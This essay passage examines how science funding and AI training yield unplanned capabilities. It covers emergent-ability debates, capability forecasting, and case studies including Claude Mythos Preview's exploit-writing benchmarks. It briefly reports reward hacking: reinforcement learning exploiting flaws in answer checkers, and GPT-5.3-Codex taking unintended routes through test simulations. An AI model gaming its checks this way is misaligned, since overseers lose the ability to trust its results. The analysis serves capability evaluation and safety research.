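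The Board's conclusion that 17 per cent of advances "cannot be foreseen at all" does not follow, because someone else may have predicted an advance that is missing from one proposal, as Gamow predicted the cosmic microwave background. The figures also rely on investigators' memories of old proposals. They are still useful evidence because they concern advances that other scientists thought important, which the NIH study could identify only through citations.

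The Board also found one advance that the NSF had refused to fund. Two mathematicians had proposed using computers to prove that four colours are enough for any map, and they later did so with their university's help. Their proposal had described the result accurately, but the NSF doubted that the result would have much influence on mathematics.

### How much a chance encounter changes

Researchers sometimes change direction because they come across something they were not looking for. *Serendipity in Science* (Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of such encounters by studying a change in how libraries shelved journals.

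Around 1981, North American research libraries adopted new cataloguing rules that changed where they shelved journals with an organisation's name in the title. The *Journal of the American Medical Association*, for example, moved from A, for "American Medical Association", to J. Anyone who went to fetch it would then pass different journals on the way. The new order was alphabetical, so it was unrelated to which journals were useful. Nahm and colleagues examined 2.4 million papers by scientists at 115 universities and compared what the scientists cited before and after their library made the change.

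In the years after the change, scientists were between 1 and 5 percentage points more likely to cite a journal they had never cited before, from a baseline of 69 per cent. They cited familiar journals about as often as before. Scientists who already cited widely outside their main field used the moved journals most. Their papers also became more innovative, as measured by whether later papers cited them in place of earlier work. Long experience in one field gave no such advantage.

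Nahm and colleagues knew the exact year of the change for only 49 of the libraries and assumed 1981 for the rest, but their results were similar when they left the rest out. The study is stronger evidence about chance than a collection of anecdotes because scientists did not choose which journals moved. But it does not measure how often discoveries are unplanned, since a scientist who finds a useful paper on the next shelf may use it to finish a project already under way.

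### The dispute over undirected research

In the 1960s, two US agencies traced finished technologies back to the research behind them and came to opposite conclusions. For *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering had teams of military and civilian specialists study the history of 20 weapon systems and other equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. The teams identified 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that first tested it. In 61 per cent of them, the researchers had been trying to meet the needs of a specific system. Only a handful came from basic science.

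The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) was a response to Hindsight's interim findings. It covered five innovations: the oral contraceptive, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (materials used in electronics) and matrix isolation (a method of trapping molecules in a frozen gas to study them). All five originated in "non-mission" research, which scientists do for the sake of knowledge. Such research made up about 70 per cent of the events in their histories.

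The usual explanation for the disagreement is timing. Hindsight counted only work done after 1945, and reported that some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, compared with about nine years for directed research. In the TRACES data, about 70 per cent of the non-mission events, but only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones, took place more than 20 years before the innovation. If we discard everything older than 20 years, and assume that all the other events followed the mission-oriented timing, the non-mission share of events falls from 70 per cent to about half. By this rough estimate, the cutoff accounts for some of the gap, but far from all of it.

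The rest presumably comes from which technologies the studies chose and how they counted. Hindsight gave the transistor the same weight as a minor improvement to a component. Each agency also had a stake in the answer, since the Defense Department funded directed research and the NSF funded undirected research.

Neither study shows how often research missed its own goal. Scientists with no application in mind may find exactly what they were looking for, and only the later use is unplanned. Hindsight does, however, contain good evidence that planners with a clear goal failed to predict how much they would have to discover to reach it. Work on the Lance missile, the Bullpup missile and the C-141 cargo aircraft began after mistaken assurances that the necessary science and technology already existed. For Lance, about 41 per cent of the events came after development had started.

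### What a stated goal predicts

A stated goal is a good guide to the general field of the results, but a much weaker guide to everything they will cover. Someone who knew only a grant's categories would miss, on average, a third or more of the categories of its papers. The stated goal also becomes less reliable with time. Aslan and colleagues found that each extra year between the start of a grant and a paper made an unexpected category nearly 1 percentage point more likely.

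Each additional category listed on a grant made an unexpected one about 1.7 percentage points less likely, presumably because a longer list leaves fewer categories outside it. A rule that penalised researchers for departing from their declared goals would therefore encourage them to declare more goals, or vaguer ones, which would make the declarations less informative.

A more serious difficulty for anyone reviewing research that could be misused is that a project can produce a dangerous result nobody planned while staying within its declared subject. If a team working on an influenza vaccine accidentally made the virus more contagious, the grant and the paper could have identical categories, such as "influenza" and "immunization", and the project would score zero for unexpectedness.

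## How training produces abilities nobody aimed at

Pre-training is not directed at any particular subject, because its only objective is to lower the average error in predicting text. At least five mechanisms in pre-training and later training lead to abilities nobody aimed at. Some make an ability unplanned, while others make it hard to predict or easy to miss.

### Skills that help with prediction

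Suppose one character in a story hides a key while another is out of the room. To predict what the second character will say on returning, a model has to separate what has happened from what that character has seen. Nobody sets this as a task, but training strengthens whatever lowers the prediction error, and tracking characters' beliefs lowers it. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, describes this as indirect acquisition and finds parallels in robotics. Robots that researchers selected for their ability to forage also came to signal to one another, and a robotic hand that learned to solve a Rubik's cube also became skilled at handling objects.

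Training is less likely to produce skills that are only remotely connected to its objective, so it is surprising that language models acquire so many of them. Nolfi's explanation is that almost any gain in understanding reduces the prediction error, and that text is easier to predict than a physical environment, where small differences grow into large ones. Models also have an enormous amount of text to learn from. This explanation is convincing, but it works best in hindsight. Almost any human skill could help to predict some piece of writing, so the explanation gives little idea of which skills a particular model will acquire, or when.

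Some of these skills have little to do with writing. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that language models got better at working as simple recommendation systems as they grew, a job for which engineers normally build specialised algorithms. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that developers of modern AI have many methods but mostly use them to harness one general predictor. If so, even the abilities that developers now aim at draw on a process they did not design skill by skill.

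### A predictable average and unpredictable parts

Developers can predict the average error itself quite well. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the usual form of a scaling law as

L(C) = αC^(−β),

where C is training compute, L is the part of the loss that further training can remove, and α and β are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. Ganguli and colleagues note that such formulas fit the data closely over several orders of magnitude, so a company can estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying for it.

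The same formula is little help in predicting particular abilities. Ganguli and colleagues called it paradoxical that a model's loss is highly predictable while its specific capabilities are not. They compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to forecast than the temperature on a given day.

A model can get much better at one skill while its average loss barely changes. Suppose sums make up one in every 10,000 pieces of text, and the probability a model gives the right digit rises from one in a hundred to almost one. The loss on those pieces falls from about 4.6 to almost zero, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0005. Anyone watching only the average would probably miss the change.

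A model's abilities can change a lot while its loss falls only a little. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November 2026. Loss on the company's own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. That means the probability models typically gave to the correct next piece of code rose from about 37 to 47 per cent. Nobody could have worked out from those two percentages that the later models would do original mathematics.

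### Tasks with many steps

An ability can also seem to arrive suddenly because of how people score it. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.1% | 5 |
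| 0.9 | about 35% | 9 |
| 0.99 | about 90% | 9.9 |

A tester who gives credit for each step sees scores of 5, 9 and 9.9, which look like ordinary progress. If the tester gives credit only for finished tasks, the first model completes almost none, the second a third, and the third nearly all. The first model is also easy to mistake for one with no ability at all, because it has about a 91 per cent chance of completing none of the tasks on a test of 100.

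A pass mark can also make gradual improvement look sudden, even on a task with a single step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a test that records only whether an underlying score is above a threshold. The score rises gradually with the model's size, but the recorded result switches from 0 to 1 at a single size.

All-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the right choice, so these jumps are not always just artefacts of scoring. An intruder who must get past ten defences gains little from getting past nine. The rise from 0.1 to 35 per cent is therefore the change that matters to the network's defender, even though accuracy on each step improved smoothly. Real steps are also not independent. A model that corrects its own mistakes can do better than p¹⁰, and one early error can make all the later steps fail.

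### Abilities that need the right prompt

Sometimes a model already has an ability, and people find a new way to elicit it. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a model accepts any input on any subject, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to type something that reveals them. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play but unintentionally released a general model, and players found inputs that got it to discuss anything they liked.

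Developers who first test elicitation methods on small models may reasonably abandon some that would help larger ones. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists several techniques that help only large models. Fine-tuning on written instructions, for example, made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, and improved them only at around 100 billion. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering also began to help at about that size.

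*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes recent findings that post-training often brings out latent capabilities, so models with similar amounts of training compute can perform very differently.

### Strategies found by trial and error

Reinforcement learning adds a search for actions that earn reward. The learner varies its actions at random, and training makes those that earned more reward more likely. Designers choose the reward but not the actions. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the board game Go this way, by playing against itself with no human games to copy.

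Nolfi thinks this difference limits what text prediction alone can produce. People wrote the text and other people can understand it, so human abilities should be enough to predict it. A model that learns only from text should therefore not develop kinds of ability unknown to humans, though it might still exceed people at familiar skills. Trial and error has no such limit, because it reinforces any strategy that works. Even if Nolfi is right about text, the limit would not apply to current frontier models, which are trained both ways.

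What counts as unplanned is less obvious here. If developers reward a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, they intend it to get better at mathematics, and only its strategy is new. That strategy may be an unfamiliar method of proof or a way to exploit a flaw in the program that checks the answers. It may also be useful for other tasks. Persistence on long problems, for example, would help a model both prove theorems and break into computer systems.

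The scaling laws above do not cover this stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that the loss helps forecast a model's strength after pre-training but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan published figures that show how much models with similar loss can differ in capability. According to The Rupture Brief, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability.

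Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't establish a cause, but it fits Kaplan's figures. If more progress now comes from reinforcement learning, the best-established forecasting tool covers less of it.

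### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often abilities appear without warning, and the word "emergent" has made the argument harder to follow. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find that the literature uses the word both for sudden jumps in scores as models grow and for abilities that nobody trained a model to have. The first meaning concerns whether an advance was foreseen, and the second whether it was planned. Krakauer et al. think neither matches the usual scientific meaning, which requires a system's parts to become organised in a way that allows a new, simpler description of the whole.

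Wei and colleagues used the first meaning, calling an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They collected examples in which scores stayed near chance across several model sizes and then rose well above it. The table lists some of these, with the model size and training compute at which each ability appeared. The models are OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM.

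| Task | Model | Weights | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
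| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, the last row, when it was given one example. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a different kind of model. PaLM was the same general kind of model as GPT-3, but it succeeded once Google made it large enough. GPT-3's developers had the right test but misjudged what a model would need to pass it.

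Three-digit addition became the standard example of an ability that appears suddenly as models grow. Ganguli and colleagues reported that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, while the 13-billion model got 8 per cent and the 175-billion model 80 per cent. The improvement looks more gradual when measured per digit. If each answer has four digits and the model gets each one right independently, accuracy per digit rose from below 32 per cent to 53 and then 95 per cent, which is still fast.

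In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) tested predictions drawn from this idea. They asked four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, to add four-digit numbers and multiply two-digit numbers. As the models got larger, performance jumped when the researchers counted only fully correct answers, but the same answers showed steady improvement when they counted how many pieces of each would need changing. With many more test problems, they found that even the smallest model was above chance. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

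Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the BIG-Bench abilities that Wei had marked as emergent appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point only if the model rates the correct option highest. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth. They also warned that jumps could appear by chance, because BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 families of models, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations.

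Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were flat. But they thought a lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, and noted that no one could predict from the improvement in loss where the scores would rise.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, raises two further objections. The first is that some jumps remain under continuous measures, including on modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. The second concerns one of the criteria Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as a jump, which divides the total improvement by the median step from one model to the next. If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent, the total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives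 8.5. That is too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the last step a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, was less careful in its publicity, reporting that the paper could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable models with emergent capabilities. Quanta Magazine noted that other scientists did not think the paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

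The worry would remain even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every case. They could redraw GPT-3's arithmetic as a smooth curve because somebody had written an arithmetic test, and there is no curve for an ability that nobody has tested. If they are right, an ability is foreseeable when somebody thinks to measure it in smaller models, with enough test problems and a score that gives partial credit. Testers would have a harder problem if Wei's side were right, because even an ability they were already measuring could arrive without warning. Neither result would show whether anyone had aimed at the ability.

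A sudden jump in ability can also be predictable. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 study that measured how much 34 models benefited from earlier text in the prompt. Every model with more than one layer improved abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion pieces of training text, as a particular circuit formed in the network. The measure was continuous, so pass-or-fail scoring does not explain the jump. Because the jump came at about the same point in all of these models, a researcher who had seen it in a few could have predicted it in the next.

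### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Schaeffer and colleagues worked mostly with jumps that others had already published. Forecasting a score before seeing it is harder, and several groups have since tried to find out when this is possible.

One approach compares models by their loss instead of their size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the similar Chinese exam C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems), models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

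The threshold also appeared when Du and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the correct option on the two exams, which counts against the idea that it was only an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. The Brier score was less clear, because it had already begun to improve before the threshold. The 2.2 figure is specific to their text and their way of dividing it into pieces. More importantly, they found the threshold by training models that passed it, and someone who had only the models above 2.2 could not have predicted it from their scores.

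In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used an earlier study of 46 tasks to check how often the loss predicts a score. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then improved sharply. Some of these patterns depended on details of the experiment. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean trend in another's.

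The 39 per cent figure probably understates what forecasters could do. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if performance on it closely fitted a simple formula, and sometimes a task appeared to have no trend because the models tested were too similar to reveal one. Even so, a developer cannot assume that forecasting will work for one task because it worked for another.

Luck adds another difficulty, because developers start training from random weights and can rarely afford to train a large model more than once. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of copies of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random starting point, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the copies split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful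 copies rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could have seen a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the random starting points.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a small version of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model. They made 80 copies, reset the last layers of each, and retrained them on news articles mixed with 10 per cent MMLU multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because they had not learned the required answer format. The rest scored 25 per cent or more. A continuous measure showed the same two groups (p < 0.001), so the scoring method did not cause the split. A version three times larger learned the format every time.

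These models are small or partly rebuilt, and it is uncertain how much luck matters in a full frontier training run. If it matters at all, a developer could at best forecast the probability that a model will gain an ability. One company's model might also lack an ability that a rival's model has, even if the rival's model is the same size or smaller.

Better methods have reduced the errors. Hu and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the 39 per cent study, trained a neural network on the records of 144 training runs and used it to predict scores on 66 tasks. Given the first 20 per cent of a new run, it predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula, even though they supplied the formula with the true future loss. The network also worked on tasks left out of its training, but it still needed early scores on each one.

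The most striking improvement deals with tasks on which small models score almost nothing. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) make a test easier by degrees, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. A small model that fails every problem unaided may solve some with half the solution in front of it. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a larger hint has much the same effect as a larger model, so they could fit both at once. In its simplest form, their formula is

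score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))),

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the size of the hint, and the three β values are constants. Setting H to zero then gives the expected score of a larger model with no help.

They tested this on GSM8K with a series of models called Delphi. They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, and hints from a stronger model that had seen the solutions, to forecast the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score of 25.9 per cent, while a standard formula was off by 13 points. Across several families of models and three sets of problems, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the standard formula predicted a score close to 100 per cent for a model that scored 12 per cent.

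This is good evidence that some abilities that look unpredictable are merely hard to measure in small models. But the forecasts depended on averaging out chance differences between training runs. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only one run at each size of the Delphi series, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous capabilities. A team would first have to name the capability and write problems for it with worked solutions, a step the researchers expect to become harder as models improve. Nolfi distinguishes predicting whether a model of a given size will have a particular ability from predicting all the abilities that models could develop. The forecasting work has made progress on the first problem, but its methods do not address the second, because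 each forecast begins with a task that somebody has already chosen.

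## Documented cases of unexpected AI capabilities

Many of the best-known surprises in AI look less surprising in the original papers, because the researchers were often aiming at something close to what they found or had predicted part of it.

### Early cases

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They found a single unit in the network that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the network had been trained without sentiment labels. The unit also influenced the text the network wrote, according to *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). But the researchers had sentiment in mind from the start. They noted that an earlier system had learned from novels, which have little in common with the consumer reviews in standard sentiment tests. They had not expected one unit to capture so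 much of the sentiment information.

Many lists of surprising AI abilities include GPT-3's few-shot learning, which means picking up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. OpenAI had already seen signs of this ability in GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, presents the new model as a test of whether the ability grows with size. OpenAI had therefore predicted few-shot learning, and had arguably made it a goal.

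GPT-3's ability to program was unplanned, but OpenAI was soon working on it deliberately. Chen and colleagues collected the code used to train Codex in May 2020, the same month that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, and it came to 159 gigabytes after filtering. Either the company had noticed the skill by then or it was already interested in code. An outsider could perhaps have predicted the skill from the training text. GPT-J, a smaller public model trained on a collection that was 8 per cent code, solved about 11 per cent of a set of problems on which OpenAI's general models scored almost zero.

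Chain-of-thought prompting is a clearer case of an ability that developers missed. In January 2022, about 20 months after the GPT-3 paper, a Google team led by Jason Wei reported that large models solve more problems if the examples in the prompt include written-out reasoning. Such examples raised PaLM's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems from about 18 to 57 per cent without retraining. The method also worked on versions of GPT-3 that customers were already using, so OpenAI had been selling a model with an undetected capability.

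In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, appears to stop improving, and much later learns the rule behind them. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports this in small networks trained on simple, computer-generated problems, where accuracy on new examples went from chance to perfect. The paper's abstract describes a deliberate study of how networks generalise. It mentions no accident, although a popular story says that somebody discovered grokking after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

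The networks were trained to learn the rule, so only the timing of grokking was unforeseen. Later that year, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the overall size of a network's weights. A network with large weights can fit the training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. Doing well on new examples requires weights of a moderate size, which training may take a long time to reach. Using this idea, they produced grokking in networks that worked with images, language and molecules, and removed it from the kind of problem where Power's team had found it.

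In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. It rewarded correct final answers and a set format, and gave the model no human examples of reasoning at that stage. As intended, the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose, from about 16 to 71 per cent. The model also unexpectedly began to write longer answers in which it went back, rechecked a step and tried another approach.

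DeepSeek wanted its model to reason better but had not specified habits such as rechecking its work. These habits were partly foreseeable, because OpenAI had said four months earlier that similar training taught its o1 model to correct its own mistakes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Zichen Liu and colleagues) later found that the model DeepSeek started from already rechecked its work at times, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a habit that came from pre-training.

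### Google's claim about Bengali

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* said that a Google AI program had adapted to Bengali without being trained to know the language. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, said on the programme that the AI could translate all of Bengali after a small amount of prompting in it.

The program was PaLM, and Google's paper on it lists Bengali among the training languages. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, was among those who pointed this out. Bengali made up only 0.026 per cent of the 780 billion pieces of text PaLM learned from, but that is still roughly 200 million pieces.

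Google replied that it had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate between them. This claim is much easier to defend than the broadcast's. PaLM's ability to translate may well have been unplanned, like GPT-3's ability to program, but PaLM did not learn Bengali without having seen it in training. "Not trained for" can mean either that the developer did not aim for a skill or that the training data lacked the relevant material, and the broadcast did not distinguish between the two.

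### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic first let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to selected partners, largely because of the security skills it had found in the model. The model could find vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker might use, and write exploits, which use those flaws to make software do something it should not allow.

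Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, in February, Anthropic tested it with standard analysis tools but no specialised instructions. The model found more than 500 previously unknown security flaws in open-source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). But its success rate at writing exploits on its own was close to zero, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues' *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026).

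The table compares the two models. Its figures come from Carlini's team, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced from a description (1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
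| Firefox: working exploits in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source projects: complete takeovers of a program, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: exploits of the intended flaw (898 tasks) | 15 | 157 |
| AISI's simulated network attack: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |
| AISI's simulated network attack: attacks finished, out of 10 | 0 | 3 |

The gap is modest on CyberGym, where a model only has to reproduce a flaw, and very large on tests where it has to write an exploit. On Cybench, an older set of practice challenges, Mythos Preview solved all 35 problems that Anthropic ran in all ten tries at each, so Cybench could no longer measure progress.

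Carlini and colleagues also describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The oldest flaw the model had found was 27 years old, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand, their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases.

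In the formal version of the Firefox test, Anthropic gave the models crashes that Opus 4.6 had already discovered and left out some of the browser's usual defences. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, so the 181 exploits do not represent 181 different weaknesses. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models after the testers removed those two bugs.

AISI's tests are stronger evidence because Anthropic did not run them. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. The model failed to finish a second simulation, of industrial equipment.

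A newer version of Mythos Preview later overcame that failure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten. The earlier results were out of date even though the model's name had not changed.

### Whether Anthropic was aiming at it

Carlini and colleagues attribute the model's security skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, rather than to explicit training in those skills. This is plausible, because a programmer who understands a flaw well enough to fix it has done part of the work of exploiting it.

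But only months earlier, Anthropic had been trying to make a model better at finding flaws. According to its *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a small team worked to improve Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities and to test simulated systems for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Mythos Preview's training reused any of the team's methods or data, Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train these skills would be fair for exploits but rather misleading for finding flaws.

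Mythos Preview's progress was also clearest in the skill that Anthropic had chosen not to pursue. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 security benchmarks, most of them tests of exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI found it harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million of credits into the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.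 In curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Anthropic's own results from 2025 support the sceptics on this point. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in 5 per cent of the projects with one try at each, and in over 33 per cent with 30 tries. Anthropic's researchers noticed that models several generations older also performed impressively over repeated runs. So some of what looked like a new ability in April 2026 was probably an old one that hadn't shown up because nobody had run the models enough times. The same argument doesn't work for exploits, since Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox.

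### A model that OpenAI trained to find flaws

Two months before Mythos Preview, OpenAI released a model whose security skills were partly intended. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as the first model the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". It was also the first that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its safety policy, which brings extra safeguards. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls this a precaution, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but could not rule it out.

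GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed eight. The security company Irregular also measured a gain on simulated network attacks, from 68 to 86 per cent. On tests nearer to what OpenAI had trained for, the gains were small or absent. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent on a set of known flaws in web applications, up from 87, and 72 per cent on Irregular's challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, down from 75. Irregular ran the two models with different software, so its comparisons are rough. Still, it is odd that a model trained to find flaws improved most at simulated network attacks.

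Irregular also has a harder test, CyScenarioBench, in which a model must plan and carry out attacks with several stages. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of it. Mythos Preview later scored 29.2 per cent, and Epoch AI checked with Irregular that developers' scores on this test are comparable, so the model without direct training was the more capable attacker. Mythos Preview was a newer model from another company and may have been better at almost everything, so the result does not show that direct training is useless. But a regulator who asked both companies what they had trained their models to do would have learned little about which model was more dangerous.

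Even a planned skill can lead to unplanned behaviour. In two of OpenAI's simulations, GPT-5.3-Codex found a route the designers had not intended, so they had to repair the tests.

### Whether anyone saw Mythos Preview coming

Many people expected AI models to become better at hacking. Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that progress "could become quite fast", and in December OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity capability. Neither company predicted when the improvements would come or how large they would be.

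AISI had followed the skill since 2023 and did have measurements. It rates tasks by how long they take a human expert, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow to about 2.8 times its starting value at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second. Mythos Preview then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

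By a rough calculation, Mythos Preview far exceeded the trend in task length. AISI gives Sonnet 4.5, from about six months earlier, a task length of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months would have raised that to about 40 minutes. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours. The calculation exaggerates the surprise if Sonnet 4.5 was behind the best models of its time. It may also understate Mythos Preview's ability, because AISI had no tasks longer than these and limited how much text the model could process on each one.

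Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat the trends, and AISI was not sure whether they were isolated jumps or the start of a faster trend. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. A fluke is less likely because the two models came from different companies.

The jump in exploit writing was harder to foresee than the general trend. Exploits take many steps, so Opus 4.6's near-zero score could have hidden steady improvement. Cheng and colleagues say that when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture what it could do. Two suitable ones appeared over the following weeks. On one, ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took full control of the target program using each of 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model in Anthropic's comparison took full control using any of them.

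Anthropic also saw a jump in general ability, which fits its explanation that the security skills were a by-product. Its internal capability index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the analysts split the data. After interviewing the people involved, the company credited the gains it could identify to human research, not help from AI. It published few details because the research is sensitive. Anthropic may thus have expected a strong model some time before April without expecting it to produce 181 Firefox exploits.

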